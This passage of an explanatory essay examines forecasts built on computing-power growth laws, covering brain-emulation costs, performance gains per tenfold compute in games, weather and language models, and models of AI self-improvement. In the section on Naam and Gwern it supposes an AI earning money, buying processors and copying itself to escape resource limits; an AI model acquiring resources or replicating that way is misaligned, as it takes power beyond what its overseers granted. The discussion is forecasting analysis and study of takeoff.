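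Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that the simulation lacks plasticity, the brain's ability to change its own connections. It also leaves out neuromodulators, which are chemicals that alter how whole groups of neurons respond, and represents sensory input only crudely. He described the work as evidence that such a simulation is technically feasible, and said that running a model on a supercomputer doesn't make it complete or accurate. The same caution applies to the human-scale networks. The Digital Twin Brain's activity matched brain-scan signals across the cortex with a correlation of 0.75, but the team had tuned the model to match those signals.

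The Fugaku run also allows a check on the 2008 roadmap. Feng and colleagues report an estimated speed of 7.31 petaflop/s. The run took 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, so that second required 2.3 × 10^17 operations, or about 26 billion per neuron. If human neurons take the same amount, 86 billion of them need 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second, which is within a factor of five of the roadmap's 10^22. For simpler models of mouse neurons, with at most five compartments, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate between 300,000 and 4 million operations a second per neuron. The extra detail therefore multiplies the computation by 6,500 to 87,000, or 13 to 16 doublings, compared with about 13 doublings for going from a mouse cortex to a human brain.

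### Dates from the mouse cortex

The mouse-cortex run is a good starting point for a forecast because it still falls well short of simulating a human brain in real time. A human brain has about 9,600 times as many neurons as the model, and simulating it in real time also requires a 32-fold gain in speed, or five doublings. The table starts from November 2025 and again assumes one doubling every two years.

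| Growth of cost with number of neurons | Doublings needed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 36 years | 2062 |
| Quadratic | 31 | 63 years | 2088 |
| Cubic | 45 | 89 years | 2115 |
| Exponential, doubling with every billion neurons | 91 | 182 years | about 2208 |
| Exponential, doubling with every neuron | 86 billion | 172 billion years | never |

The doubter expected a wait of a century to millennia. From this starting point, a century means 50 doublings, which would fit a cost that grows with the number of neurons to the power 3.4. It would also fit a linear cost if each neuron needed nearly four billion times as much computation as in the mouse model, which would put the required level of detail between the roadmap's protein complexes and its single molecules. Both explanations are possible in principle, but nothing in the simulations so far suggests a power anywhere near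 3.4.

A wait of millennia is much harder to defend. If computing power kept doubling steadily, the wait would last a thousand years only if the computation needed grew with about the 37th power of the number of neurons, or if each neuron took 10^145 times as much computation as in the mouse model. Tracking every molecule would take only about 10^21 times as much computation as the roadmap's model with ion channels. The wait could therefore last millennia only if computers almost stopped improving, which depends on the hardware trend rather than the growth law.

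The optimist's linear law fits the measurements better, but the date of 2062 assumes that all 18 doublings can be used. Thirteen of them are needed to simulate more neurons, which can be spread across extra processors. The other five are needed for speed, which extra processors may not improve. The mouse run used about seven million processor cores for nine million neurons, or little more than one neuron per core. To go faster, programmers would have to split single neurons across cores or shorten the time each step takes, but processor clock rates have hardly changed since 2004.

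An emulation running 32 times slower than a real brain wouldn't need those five doublings, so it could be built by about 2052. Arkhipov says a macaque monkey's brain, with six billion neurons, would already fit on Fugaku. But a simulation that fits in memory can still be too slow to be useful. If the running time grows in proportion to the number of neurons, simulating one second of the monkey's brain activity would take about six hours.

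The doubter starts from a 100,000-fold shortfall for simplified neurons in about 2011. By 2023, the Digital Twin Brain simulated the full number of neurons but ran 65 to 119 times too slowly. That is about ten doublings in 12 years, faster than one every two years. The comparison is rough because the two projects modelled neurons differently, but at this level of detail only six or seven doublings remain. The doubter's prediction of a long wait therefore depends on the claim that simplified neurons are not good enough.

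### Looking for an exponential

The computation needed to emulate a brain could still grow exponentially with its size if something in the brain's physics requires it, and quantum mechanics is the most obvious candidate. The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells, carry out quantum computations that matter for consciousness. In 2000, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that collisions with surrounding molecules would destroy such quantum states within 10^−13 seconds at most, whereas neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire. Hameroff and two colleagues disputed his assumptions and calculated 10^−5 to 10^−4 seconds, which is still shorter than the time a neuron takes to fire.

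Even if quantum effects matter, the computation required to simulate a brain need not grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Suppose that every synapse contains a molecule whose behaviour depends on 20 entangled qubits. An exact simulation then needs about a million amplitudes per synapse, which adds 20 doublings, or 40 years. But the simulation can treat each molecule separately, so twice as many synapses still take twice as much computation. The computation grows exponentially with the size of the brain only if entanglement links the molecules of very many neurons and lasts long enough to affect when they fire, for which there is no good evidence.

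There is better evidence that brains are chaotic, but chaos is a weaker reason to expect an exponential cost. An emulation can't match the original brain spike for spike for long, but it doesn't need to, because the person would also have had slightly different thoughts if a few ion channels had opened at other moments. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested tolerating errors smaller than the brain's "noise floor", which is how much its responses vary across repeats of the same test. An emulation that stays within this range behaves like the original.

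A stricter standard is possible over short periods. In the ZAPBench test, a program receives ten seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons of a larval zebrafish and must predict the next 30 seconds. A comparable test of a human emulation would need recordings that nobody can make, so the obstacle would again be measurement, not the number of operations.

The doubter also suggested that ordinary computers are badly suited to the task. CerebroSim supports this, since it used only about 1 per cent of its processors' arithmetic capacity. A program that used all of that capacity would run about 90 times faster, a gain of between six and seven doublings, or about 13 years. The slowdown is large, but the weak-scaling result suggests that it stays roughly constant as the network grows.

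Exponential growth in computation is a more serious risk in setting up the simulation than in running it. Before a program can simulate a brain, someone has to find the strength of each synapse and the properties of each neuron. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of unknown values, so researchers don't try them all. They measure as many values as they can and adjust the rest step by step in whichever direction improves the match with recordings. Newer simulation programs can calculate that direction automatically.

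Zanichelli and colleagues give no general estimate of what such fitting costs, because the cost varies too much with the model and the data. They also note that different settings can produce the same overall activity. A model can therefore match every available recording and still be wrong about what the brain would do in a new situation. More computing power doesn't remove this ambiguity, but experiments that switch particular neurons on or off can reduce it.

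### Kurzweil, Myers and the genome

In August 2010, Kurzweil gave a talk about reverse-engineering the brain, which means working out how it functions well enough to build a computer model of it. Press reports said he had promised this by 2020. The biologist PZ Myers attacked the talk on his blog, and Kurzweil replied that he had said 2030. The neurologist Steven Novella reviewed the exchange in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, on Skepticblog.

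Kurzweil's argument began with the human genome, which takes up about 800 million bytes, or about 50 million after compression. He reasoned that the brain's design before it meets the outside world can't contain more information than the genome, since the genome guides the brain's growth. He added that the brain repeats the same modules, about ten billion times in the cerebellum and a billion times in the cortex. Myers objected that genes encode proteins, not a brain, and that the proteins build the brain through a long series of interactions with each other and their surroundings. Novella agreed, and pointed out that the visual cortex doesn't develop properly without input from the eyes. He also thought each repetition of a module has its own meaningful pattern of connections.

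Naming one neuron out of 86 billion takes about 36 bits, so a list of the targets of 100 trillion synapses takes about 450 terabytes, nine million times as much as the compressed genome. Some of that list is probably redundant, but the genome can't specify each connection separately. Kurzweil's figure is at best a limit on the size of the rules for growing a brain. Emulating a particular person requires the result of that growth, including everything the person has learned.

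The size of a description is also a poor guide to how much computation it takes to run. The rule that planets attract each other fits on one line, but simulating their motion can still take years. Kurzweil's 50 million bytes might limit how much scientists have to understand, but not how many operations the simulation needs.

Novella accepted that Kurzweil was right about the genome project. Kurzweil often points out that about halfway through its planned 15 years, the project had read only 1 per cent of the genome, and critics expected it to take centuries. But 1 per cent is fewer than seven doublings from 100, and the speed of sequencing was doubling about every year. Novella explained that this worked because the task was linear, with the last 10 per cent as difficult as the first. He argued that understanding the brain is different and suggested, as an illustration, that each 1 per cent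 of progress might be ten times harder than the one before.

This law describes an exponential cost, with the percentage of the brain understood as the "size". If progress depended only on computing power, and that power doubled every two years, each further per cent would take 6.6 years and the second half of the task would take about 330 years. The law is hard to test because nobody can measure what percentage of the brain scientists understand.

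Both of Novella's examples have turned out less clear-cut than they looked in 2010. A commenter on his post pointed out that the genome was unfinished, because the methods of the time could not handle some highly repetitive stretches. Researchers completed the last 8 per cent only in 2022, some 19 years after the project had declared success, so the end was harder than the beginning after all. Novella's example of diminishing returns was speech recognition, whose accuracy had stopped improving much, but a brief slowdown is not enough to establish an exponential law. Within a few years, neural networks had cut the error rate sharply, and in 2016 researchers at Microsoft reported matching professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations.

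Novella also argued that the target moves, because neuroscientists keep finding new layers of complexity. The formula can account for this too. Suppose discoveries raise the estimated computation tenfold every ten years, which is 3.3 doublings, while hardware gains five doublings in the same period. The gap then closes by only 1.7 doublings a decade, and every wait becomes three times as long. If the estimate rose tenfold every six and a half years, hardware would never catch up.

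Some evidence suggests that the detail an emulation seems to need increases as researchers learn more about the brain. In the worm *C. elegans*, researchers activated neurons one at a time and found that signals often travelled differently than the wiring diagram suggested, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses. But this increase has a limit, since a simulation of every molecule would already include any such discovery. The 2008 range has also stayed in use for 17 years without moving upwards or narrowing.

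### Whether computing is the limit

The same worm is the best reason to doubt that computing power is the main obstacle, because if it were, someone would have emulated the worm long ago. The worm has about 300 neurons, which one modern GPU can easily simulate, and biologists published a map of their connections in 1986. Yet the best models reproduce only basic behaviour such as crawling, and no laboratory has recorded 90 per cent of the worm's neurons at once.

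The fruit fly is a more encouraging case. Philip Shiu and colleagues used a new wiring map of the fly's brain to build a model of more than 127,000 simple spiking neurons. They fitted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. Of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Good wiring data apparently made up for the lack of detail in the neurons, at least for these two behaviours. The model has no spontaneous activity, so it can't show what a fly's brain does without stimulation.

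Almost no wiring data exist for the human brain. The largest piece that anyone has scanned finely enough to see individual synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007 per cent of the brain. Scanning it produced 1.4 petabytes of images. Software found about 16,000 cells in them, and by the time the data were first released, people had checked and corrected 104 of those cells, spending more than three and a half hours on each. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take about 150 million working years.

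Proofreading by hand has dominated the cost of such projects. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that a complete mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million to image and $7 billion to $21 billion to proofread by hand. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, for small volumes of mammalian brain, newer AI methods have cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging. Imaging would then become the larger problem. A human brain is roughly 3,000 times the size of a mouse's, so at the Wellcome Trust's prices the images alone would cost $600 billion to $900 billion.

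The method used for computers also works for the cost of mapping neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. It halved 7.4 times in about 39 years, or once every 5.3 years. At $100 each, mapping a human brain's neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. Reducing that to $1 billion would take 13 more halvings. At the past pace, that would happen in the 2090s, about three decades later than the linear forecast for computing.

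A trend based on only two endpoints is unreliable and could be wrong in either direction. Human neurons are larger than a young zebrafish's and should cost more to map, but automatic proofreading has recently improved much faster than the average since 1986. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes human emulation as "likely a few decades away". That would require the cost of mapping to fall faster than it has so far.

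Recording living neurons is harder still. Since 2008, the amount of data that a recording can capture per second has grown about 100-fold, doubling every two and a half years. The largest recordings in mice now cover about a million neurons, just over 1 per cent of the brain, but take only two readings a second, which is too slow to catch single spikes. In humans, a single probe has recorded about 100 neurons at once. Extending the trend from there to the brain's 86 billion neurons would give a date around 2100, but the trend can't continue with present methods because brain tissue scatters light so strongly that microscopes can't distinguish cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres.

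Zanichelli and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to record a whole mammalian brain neuron by neuron in the foreseeable future. They propose mapping and recording the same small animals in full, learning how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, and then inferring the behaviour of human neurons from scans of preserved tissue. The size of a synapse in the mouse cortex reliably predicts its strength, which supports this plan. It is unknown whether the same approach works for the brain's hundreds of signalling chemicals.

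Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to combine all these requirements in one forecast by generating 100,000 scenarios. For each, the program randomly chose a level of detail (usually close to branched neurons with ion channels), a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, a curve for future computing power that eventually flattens, and completion dates for scanning and neuroscience. Emulation arrived once the scanning and neuroscience were complete and the necessary computing power was affordable. Among the scenarios in which it arrived, the median date was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080.

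Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of the scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. These shares depend heavily on the inputs, most of which were Sandberg's own guesses. When he used a different set of data on past computers, computing power came last in only 32 per cent of the scenarios and neuroscience in 51 per cent. He also assumed that serious work on scanning would start within 30 years and then take about ten, which looks optimistic compared with the cost trend since 1986.

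How much warning people would have depends on which requirement is met last. If it is computing power, researchers will emulate a mouse and then a monkey years before a human, and anyone can follow their progress. If it is neuroscience, Sandberg expects a breakthrough could follow a long period without visible progress. By then, computers might be fast enough to run many copies of the first emulation at once, or one copy much faster than a biological brain.

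## Forecasts of performance from computing power

Forecasts of AI progress usually target a chess rating, a benchmark score or the ability to do a job, whereas forecasts of brain emulation target a system of fixed size. AI forecasts therefore need a growth law that relates computing power to the quality of a result instead of the size of a system. Forecasters can calculate how many operations a deeper search takes, but not how much better it will make a chess program play, so they have to fit a curve to past results.

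### Gains per tenfold computing

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared performance with computing power in five fields. For chess they used programs from 1957 to 2019, and for Go, programs since 1990. For weather they compared the computers of the American agency NOAA with the errors in its temperature forecasts. For protein structure they found only five programs with usable figures, including two versions of AlphaFold. For oil they used the share of BP's exploratory offshore wells that succeeded, after removing a downward trend, since companies drill the easy wells first.

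In each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so the slope is the gain from ten times as much computing power. Chess and Go programs have Elo ratings, which rise when a player does better than expected from its opponents' ratings. The protein score runs from 0 to 100.

| Field | Gain per tenfold computing | Variation explained | Data points | Gain in the stricter test |
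|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 | 93 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 | 209 |
| Weather, three days ahead | error 0.33 °F smaller | 94% | 22 | 0.21 |
| Protein structure | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 | 7.5 |
| BP's drilling success | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 | 22 |

They conclude that linear improvement in performance takes exponential growth in computing power. A forecaster can use the slopes to estimate when performance will reach a given level. NOAA's three-day forecasts were wrong by 3.0 degrees Fahrenheit on average in 2017. Reducing that error by one degree takes three tenfold increases in computing power, or about ten doublings. At one doubling every two years, that is about 20 years. The engineers who built IBM's chess computer Deep Blue planned their hardware with a similar rule, expecting 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed.

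### Two rising trends

Computing power and performance both rose for decades in all five fields, and any two quantities that rise for decades are correlated. The slope may therefore include improvements that would have happened without faster computers. In MIT News' *Q&A*, Thompson responds that weather agencies test whether a longer run gives a better forecast before they buy a machine, and that forecasts improved abruptly when NOAA installed new computers. He also attributes better algorithms partly to faster hardware, because programmers keep redesigning their methods to use it.

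The last column of the table gives the results of a stricter test. It compares the change in performance from one observation to the next with the change in computing power, which removes the shared upward trend. The gain in chess falls from 242 points to 93, and the changes in computing power explain only 3 per cent of the variation. Of the three- to seven-day weather forecasts, only the three-day forecast still shows a statistically reliable effect. The test may be too strict, since it misses any benefit that takes programmers a few years to exploit.

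Running the same program with more computing power isolates the effect of hardware better. The team behind Rosetta@home, a protein-modelling project that uses volunteers' computers, did this by generating more candidate structures for each protein. The regression coefficients that Thompson and colleagues report for these tests are equivalent to 0.3 to 0.8 points on the 100-point scale for each tenfold increase in computing power, although they describe the gains in their text as 3 to 8 per cent. If the coefficients are right, most of the 6.7 points in the comparison between programs came from better programs that also used more computing power.

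There is similar evidence for chess. Thompson and colleagues cite Hippke's 2020 analysis, *Measuring hardware overhang*, which found that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary processor from 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do that in 1997. The 242-point figure therefore describes the gain from improving hardware and software together. It can support a forecast that assumes both will keep improving, but someone who only buys a faster computer should expect a smaller gain.

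### Why deeper search costs exponentially more

A chess program looks ahead through a tree of possible moves. If each player always has ten moves to choose from, there are 10,000 sequences of four moves and a million sequences of six. In this simplified game, ten times as much computing lets the program look one move further.

Real chess positions offer about 35 moves on average, but a program can skip many of them. Once it has found one good reply to a move, it can reject that move without examining every other reply. At best, this reduces the effective number of choices per move to about the square root of 35, or roughly six. Ten times as much computing would then add about 1.3 moves of look-ahead. If that raises the program's rating by 242 Elo points, each extra move adds just under 190. The computing needed grows exponentially with depth because the tree branches at every move, but the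 roughly constant gain from each extra move is an observation that could stop holding at greater depths.

Go has a much larger game tree than chess. After each player has moved once, a chess board can be in 400 different positions and a Go board in about 130,000. In 1997, shortly after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years, or even longer, for a computer to beat humans at Go.

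He didn't publish a calculation, but the growth of the tree makes his guess look reasonable. Slashdot readers quoted a 2002 *New York Times* article, which estimated that a Go program would need 30,000 years to look as far ahead as Deep Blue could in three seconds. Closing that gap would take about 38 doublings of computing power, or 76 years at one doubling every two years.

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, which is 13 doublings instead of 38. The estimate leaves out the computing used for training, and they note that it may be too low because AlphaGo's specialised chips are hard to compare with older ones.

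The estimate of the search's size was sound, but a program could win without searching that much. The 2002 article had already pointed out that Go programs also judged positions badly, and progress came from improving that judgment. Around 2006, programmers began to judge a position by playing many partly random games from it and concentrating on the moves that did best. Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown*, published about a decade after Deep Blue's victory, reported that such an algorithm could challenge strong human players. AlphaGo added neural networks trained on millions of human moves and on games against itself. These networks picked out promising moves and estimated who was winning, so the program could ignore most of the tree.

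In 2016, Hut told the journalist who had quoted him in 1997 that he had been "way off", according to a *New York Times* article reprinted in the Deccan Herald. Anyone who kept following Go programs could have revised his date almost a decade earlier. His forecast failed in the same way as the estimates for Google's quantum circuit, by assuming that the task required as much computation as one method of doing it.

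### Linear on which scale?

Whether progress looks linear depends on how people measure it. The Elo system defines the expected score of a player rated d points above an opponent as:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The odds are a program's expected score divided by its opponent's, with a draw counted as half a win. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a lead of 242 points means odds of 10^(242/400), or about four to one. In the table, two programs start out equal and one is then given more computing power, assuming that the 242-point rule holds.

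| Computing power | Elo lead | Odds | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 times as much | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 times as much | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 times as much | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |

With each tenfold increase in computing power, the Elo rating rises by the same amount and the odds are multiplied by the same factor, but the expected score gains less and less. The odds follow a power law in computing power, with an exponent of 0.6. The same games can therefore be described as showing linear progress from exponential growth in computing, if progress is measured in Elo, or progress nearly in proportion to computing, if it is measured in odds. The conversion from ratings to odds is rougher for Go, because European Go ratings use a somewhat different formula.

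The choice of scale isn't always arbitrary, though. An electricity company loses money for each degree of error in a temperature forecast, so degrees are a sensible unit. A chess engine's owner may care only about winning, and would gain almost nothing against that opponent from the last tenfold increase in the table. A forecaster should ask what someone would do with the improvement before deciding that returns are poor.

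Past results may fit more than one curve, even when performance is measured on a single scale. Thompson and colleagues also tried power laws, with exponents between 0.02 and 0.11, which fitted about as well as the straight lines. For three-day weather forecasts, computing power explains 94 per cent of the variation with a straight line and 92 per cent with a power law. The two fits give very different forecasts, however. Halving the error from 3.0 degrees to 1.5 takes about 15 doublings of computing power with the straight line and 28 with the power law. At one doubling every two years, that is 30 years or 56 years.

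Some of the straight lines can't continue for long. BP's success rate can't exceed 100 per cent, so it can't rise by 43 percentage points more than twice. A protein score can't rise above 100 either. If the weather line continued, forecasts would be perfect after nine more tenfold increases in computing power, which is very unlikely given Lorenz's work on small errors.

### The million-fold scaling law

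AI developers use similar curves to plan the training of large language models. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, found that a language model's loss fell roughly as C^(−0.05), where C is the computing used for training. Ten times as much computing therefore reduces the loss by about 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing. If computing doubled every two years, that increase would take 40 years. But in 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that pace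 the increase would take about nine years.

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that under this law accuracy improves extremely slowly with computing power, even though the resulting models have become far more impressive. Part of the explanation is that the loss is a logarithm. When it falls from 4 to 2, the probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from about 2 per cent to 14 per cent. A small improvement in predicting text can also be enough for a model to do something useful that it couldn't do before.

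The exponent of 0.05 is now mainly of historical interest. After training over 400 models, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of text they used. Their model Chinchilla was a quarter of the size of the earlier Gopher but learned from more than four times as much text, and it performed better with about the same amount of computing.

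Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula in which the loss has a floor, because no model can perfectly predict text when people could often have chosen another word. They estimated the floor at about 1.69 for their data. In their formula, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks roughly as C^(−0.15), so halving that part takes about 90 times as much computing. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the data in 2024 and got about 50 times instead. Under either version, a model with a loss of 2.0 could never halve its total loss, because 1.0 is below the floor. "Halving the loss" can therefore take a million times as much computing, take 50 to 90 times as much, or be impossible, depending on the formula and on whether it refers to the total loss or only the part above the floor.

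Since 2024, developers have also relied on two methods that these laws don't cover. One is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and is trained to favour the ones that work. The other is letting models compute for longer before answering. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord concluded from OpenAI's published charts that reinforcement learning needed about twice as many tenfold increases in computing as the second method did for the same gain in accuracy. Companies could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a small part of the total cost, but that is ending. In a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

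People who expect faster progress reply that a scaling law describes only one way of training a model. A commenter on the forum post *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argues that better methods must be possible, because humans learn from far less text than language models do. The commenter cites an Epoch AI estimate that algorithms improve about 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms have the same effect as more computing power, so a forecast that extrapolates the law from hardware alone will be too slow for as long as algorithms keep improving.

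### Index points and task lengths

Another weakness of training loss is that few users care about it. Two other measures are meant to capture what models can do. Todd explains in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the first, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, combines 37 benchmarks into a single score. The second is the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

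On Epoch AI's index, the best score has recently risen by 14 to 15 points a year. METR's time horizon grows exponentially. *The Coming Intelligence Explosion* gives the horizon's doubling time as seven months in the long run and four months for the latest doubling. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but that estimate came before a correction that lowered recent values by up to a fifth.

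The two measures largely agree, even though progress looks steady on the index and explosive in the time horizons. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 125.8 on the index and has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 and has a time horizon of 214 minutes. The difference is about 24 points, or almost six doublings of task length, so each doubling corresponds to about four points. At 14 or 15 points a year, task length would double roughly every three and a half months, which is close to what METR measured.

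The index resembles Elo in this respect. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a capability for each model, choosing the values that best explain which models succeed on which benchmarks. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. But the zero point is arbitrary, so a model with 167 points isn't 11 per cent better than one with 150. A steady rise on the index shows that models are passing harder benchmarks at a steady rate, but it can't show whether the benefits to users or the economy grow linearly or exponentially.

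Time horizons have more meaningful units, but it is easy to read too much into them. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers that a program can check. A time horizon of 16 hours also doesn't mean that a model can do two days of an employee's work reliably, because the model completes tasks of that length only half the time. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that a model has a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under that assumption, a model with a 16-hour time horizon completes five-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time and reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Doubling the time horizon then means halving the failure rate per minute.

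METR tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, in March 2026. It reported a time horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its tasks don't give reliable measurements beyond that length. Growing from 16 hours to a working month of about 167 hours takes 3.4 doublings. If the trend continues, that would take about 14 months with a doubling every four months, or two years with one every seven. Neither date is a forecast of when a model will do a month's work reliably, and METR would need longer tasks to check either one.

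Growth in training computing measures what developers put in, and it is the easiest of these trends to connect to money and electricity. If the time horizon doubles every four months while training computing grows 4.5-fold a year, task length has grown roughly as training computing to the power 1.4. But this again compares two rising trends. Better algorithms, better data and longer computing per answer all contributed, so nobody should expect that power to hold if one developer simply trains the same kind of model for longer. Ord has also asked whether the cost of running these systems is rising along with task length, which a chart of time horizons alone doesn't show.

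### Naam's argument against a runaway

All these trends come from a period when people did most of the research. If AI systems take over improving AI, each improvement could speed up the next. By early 2014, the science fiction writer Ramez Naam had written two posts arguing that this would not cause a sudden runaway. One reason he gave, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, was that the difficulty of most interesting problems grows faster than linearly. If designing an intelligence of N takes effort proportional to N squared, an AI twice as intelligent as its designers can design one only √2 times as intelligent as they are, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

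His second post, *Why AIs Won't Ascend in the Blink of an Eye*, uses a clearer model. It defines intelligence as the ability to do AI research, and assumes that an AI of intelligence 1 can build one of intelligence 2. Each new AI then builds the next. The table follows one version of this model for five generations. In the middle column, every generation has the same amount of time and computing power. In the last column, computing power doubles with each generation, and the work an AI can do is proportional to its intelligence times its computing power.

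| Difficulty of building intelligence N | Fifth generation, fixed computing | Fifth generation, doubling computing |
|---|---|---|
| N | 32, still doubling | 32,768, growing ever faster |
| N² | 3.8, approaching 4 | 32, still doubling |
| 2^N | 3.9, approaching 4 | 8.9, gaining slightly more than 1 each time |

If computing power is fixed, intelligence levels off whether difficulty grows quadratically or exponentially, and in this example it reaches the same value under both laws. Naam emphasised exponential difficulty, but in his model quadratic difficulty is enough to prevent a runaway. If computing power grows, intelligence can keep doubling under the quadratic law, but under the exponential law each doubling of computing power adds little more than one unit of intelligence, as with qubits in the Jülich simulations.

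In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern disputes the assumption that an AI's resources are fixed. A capable AI could earn money, buy more processors or use its existing ones more efficiently. Gwern also objects that an AI can always copy itself, so it would never have to settle for a successor 70 per cent as intelligent. An AI would still change the world if its growth levelled off far above human ability.

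Gwern argues more broadly that complexity theory reveals little about how much an advantage is worth. An approximate answer is often good enough for an AI, as in the travelling-salesman problem, and small advantages can add up. In 2016, the best chess program had an Elo rating 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's highest, which gives it an expected score of 94 per cent in one game. Treating that as its chance of winning each game, Gwern calculates that it would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. Similarly, humans have about 113 times as many neurons as cats, which looks like a large increase for little improvement if one compares single abilities, yet only humans have built cities and gone to the moon.

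These objections show that a steep growth law alone doesn't keep AI weak, but not that a runaway will happen, because somebody has to provide the additional resources. A single AI can copy itself only onto computers that exist, and chip factories take years to build. Hertling, another novelist, replied to Naam in *The Singularity Is Still Closer Than It Appears* (2014) that the question resembles the Drake equation, a product of several probabilities that nobody knows precisely. Naam also thought that very little work was going into strong AI because incentives were lacking, a premise that has certainly failed.

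### How quickly each doubling comes

The forum post *Why AI may not foom* considers how long each improvement takes, where Naam counts generations. Suppose an AI works on its own software, and doubling the quality of the software doubles the speed of the work. Doublings then come at a steady pace only if each is exactly twice as hard as the one before. If each is three times as hard, each takes one and a half times as long as the last, and ten doublings take 113 years if the first takes one year.

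If each doubling is one and a half times as hard as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long. If the first takes a year, any number of doublings will total less than four years, so in theory the software becomes infinitely good in year four. A comment on *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* points to a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which whether doublings speed up or slow down also depends on the returns to software research.

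Economists write the same idea as a differential equation, in which the AI's capability, A, increases at the rate kA^r. When r is 1, A grows exponentially. When r is below 1, growth is slower, and when r is above 1, A reaches infinity in a finite time. In one version of the model with constant computing power, r equals 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how much additional researchers speed up progress and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. A runaway, with r above 1, then requires λ to be larger than β, so the dispute is about which of two numbers is larger, and both are difficult to measure.

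*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that this equation overstates how easily runaway growth can occur. The equation leaves out the generation time, the time it takes to build an improved AI and put it to work on the next one. If that time can't shrink towards zero, capability can't reach infinity at a finite date, however large each improvement is. Training runs last weeks or months, and experiments and chip production take time too. Growth could still be faster than exponential for a while. For instance, if capability A grows at a rate of A log A, it rises as an exponential of an exponential but stays finite on every date. A forecaster who finds faster-than-exponential growth in the data therefore can't assume that capability will reach infinity at a finite date.

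### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic has published the most direct figures. In *When AI builds itself*, it reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In September it announced that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to ratings made by its own models. The company also writes that fully autonomous self-improvement hasn't arrived and isn't inevitable. Jack Clark, one of its founders, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that by the end of 2028 an AI will more likely than not be able to build a better version of itself entirely on its own.

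The share of code that an AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up research. Amdahl's law applies to research as it does to parallel processors. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the researcher works only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did 26 per cent of all the work instantly, the remaining 74 per cent would limit the gain to a factor of 1.35. Experiments also compete for a limited supply of chips. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

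Epoch AI's index gives a rough test, because runaway AI progress should make it rise ever faster. Its rise sped up in early 2024, but that was before AI wrote much of Anthropic's code, so AI help with coding can hardly be the reason. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best score rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year, which is only slightly faster than the existing trend of 14 to 15. That month, Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that results on OpenAI's own research tasks had stayed flat.

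A steady rise in the index doesn't prove Clark wrong, however. If new ideas are becoming harder to find, progress would have slowed without help from AI, and that help may have kept the rise steady. Computing power was also growing throughout. To separate these effects, a forecaster would need to know how fast the index rises when computing power and the number of human researchers stay constant, and how that rate changes as the AI improves. The published trends don't include either figure.
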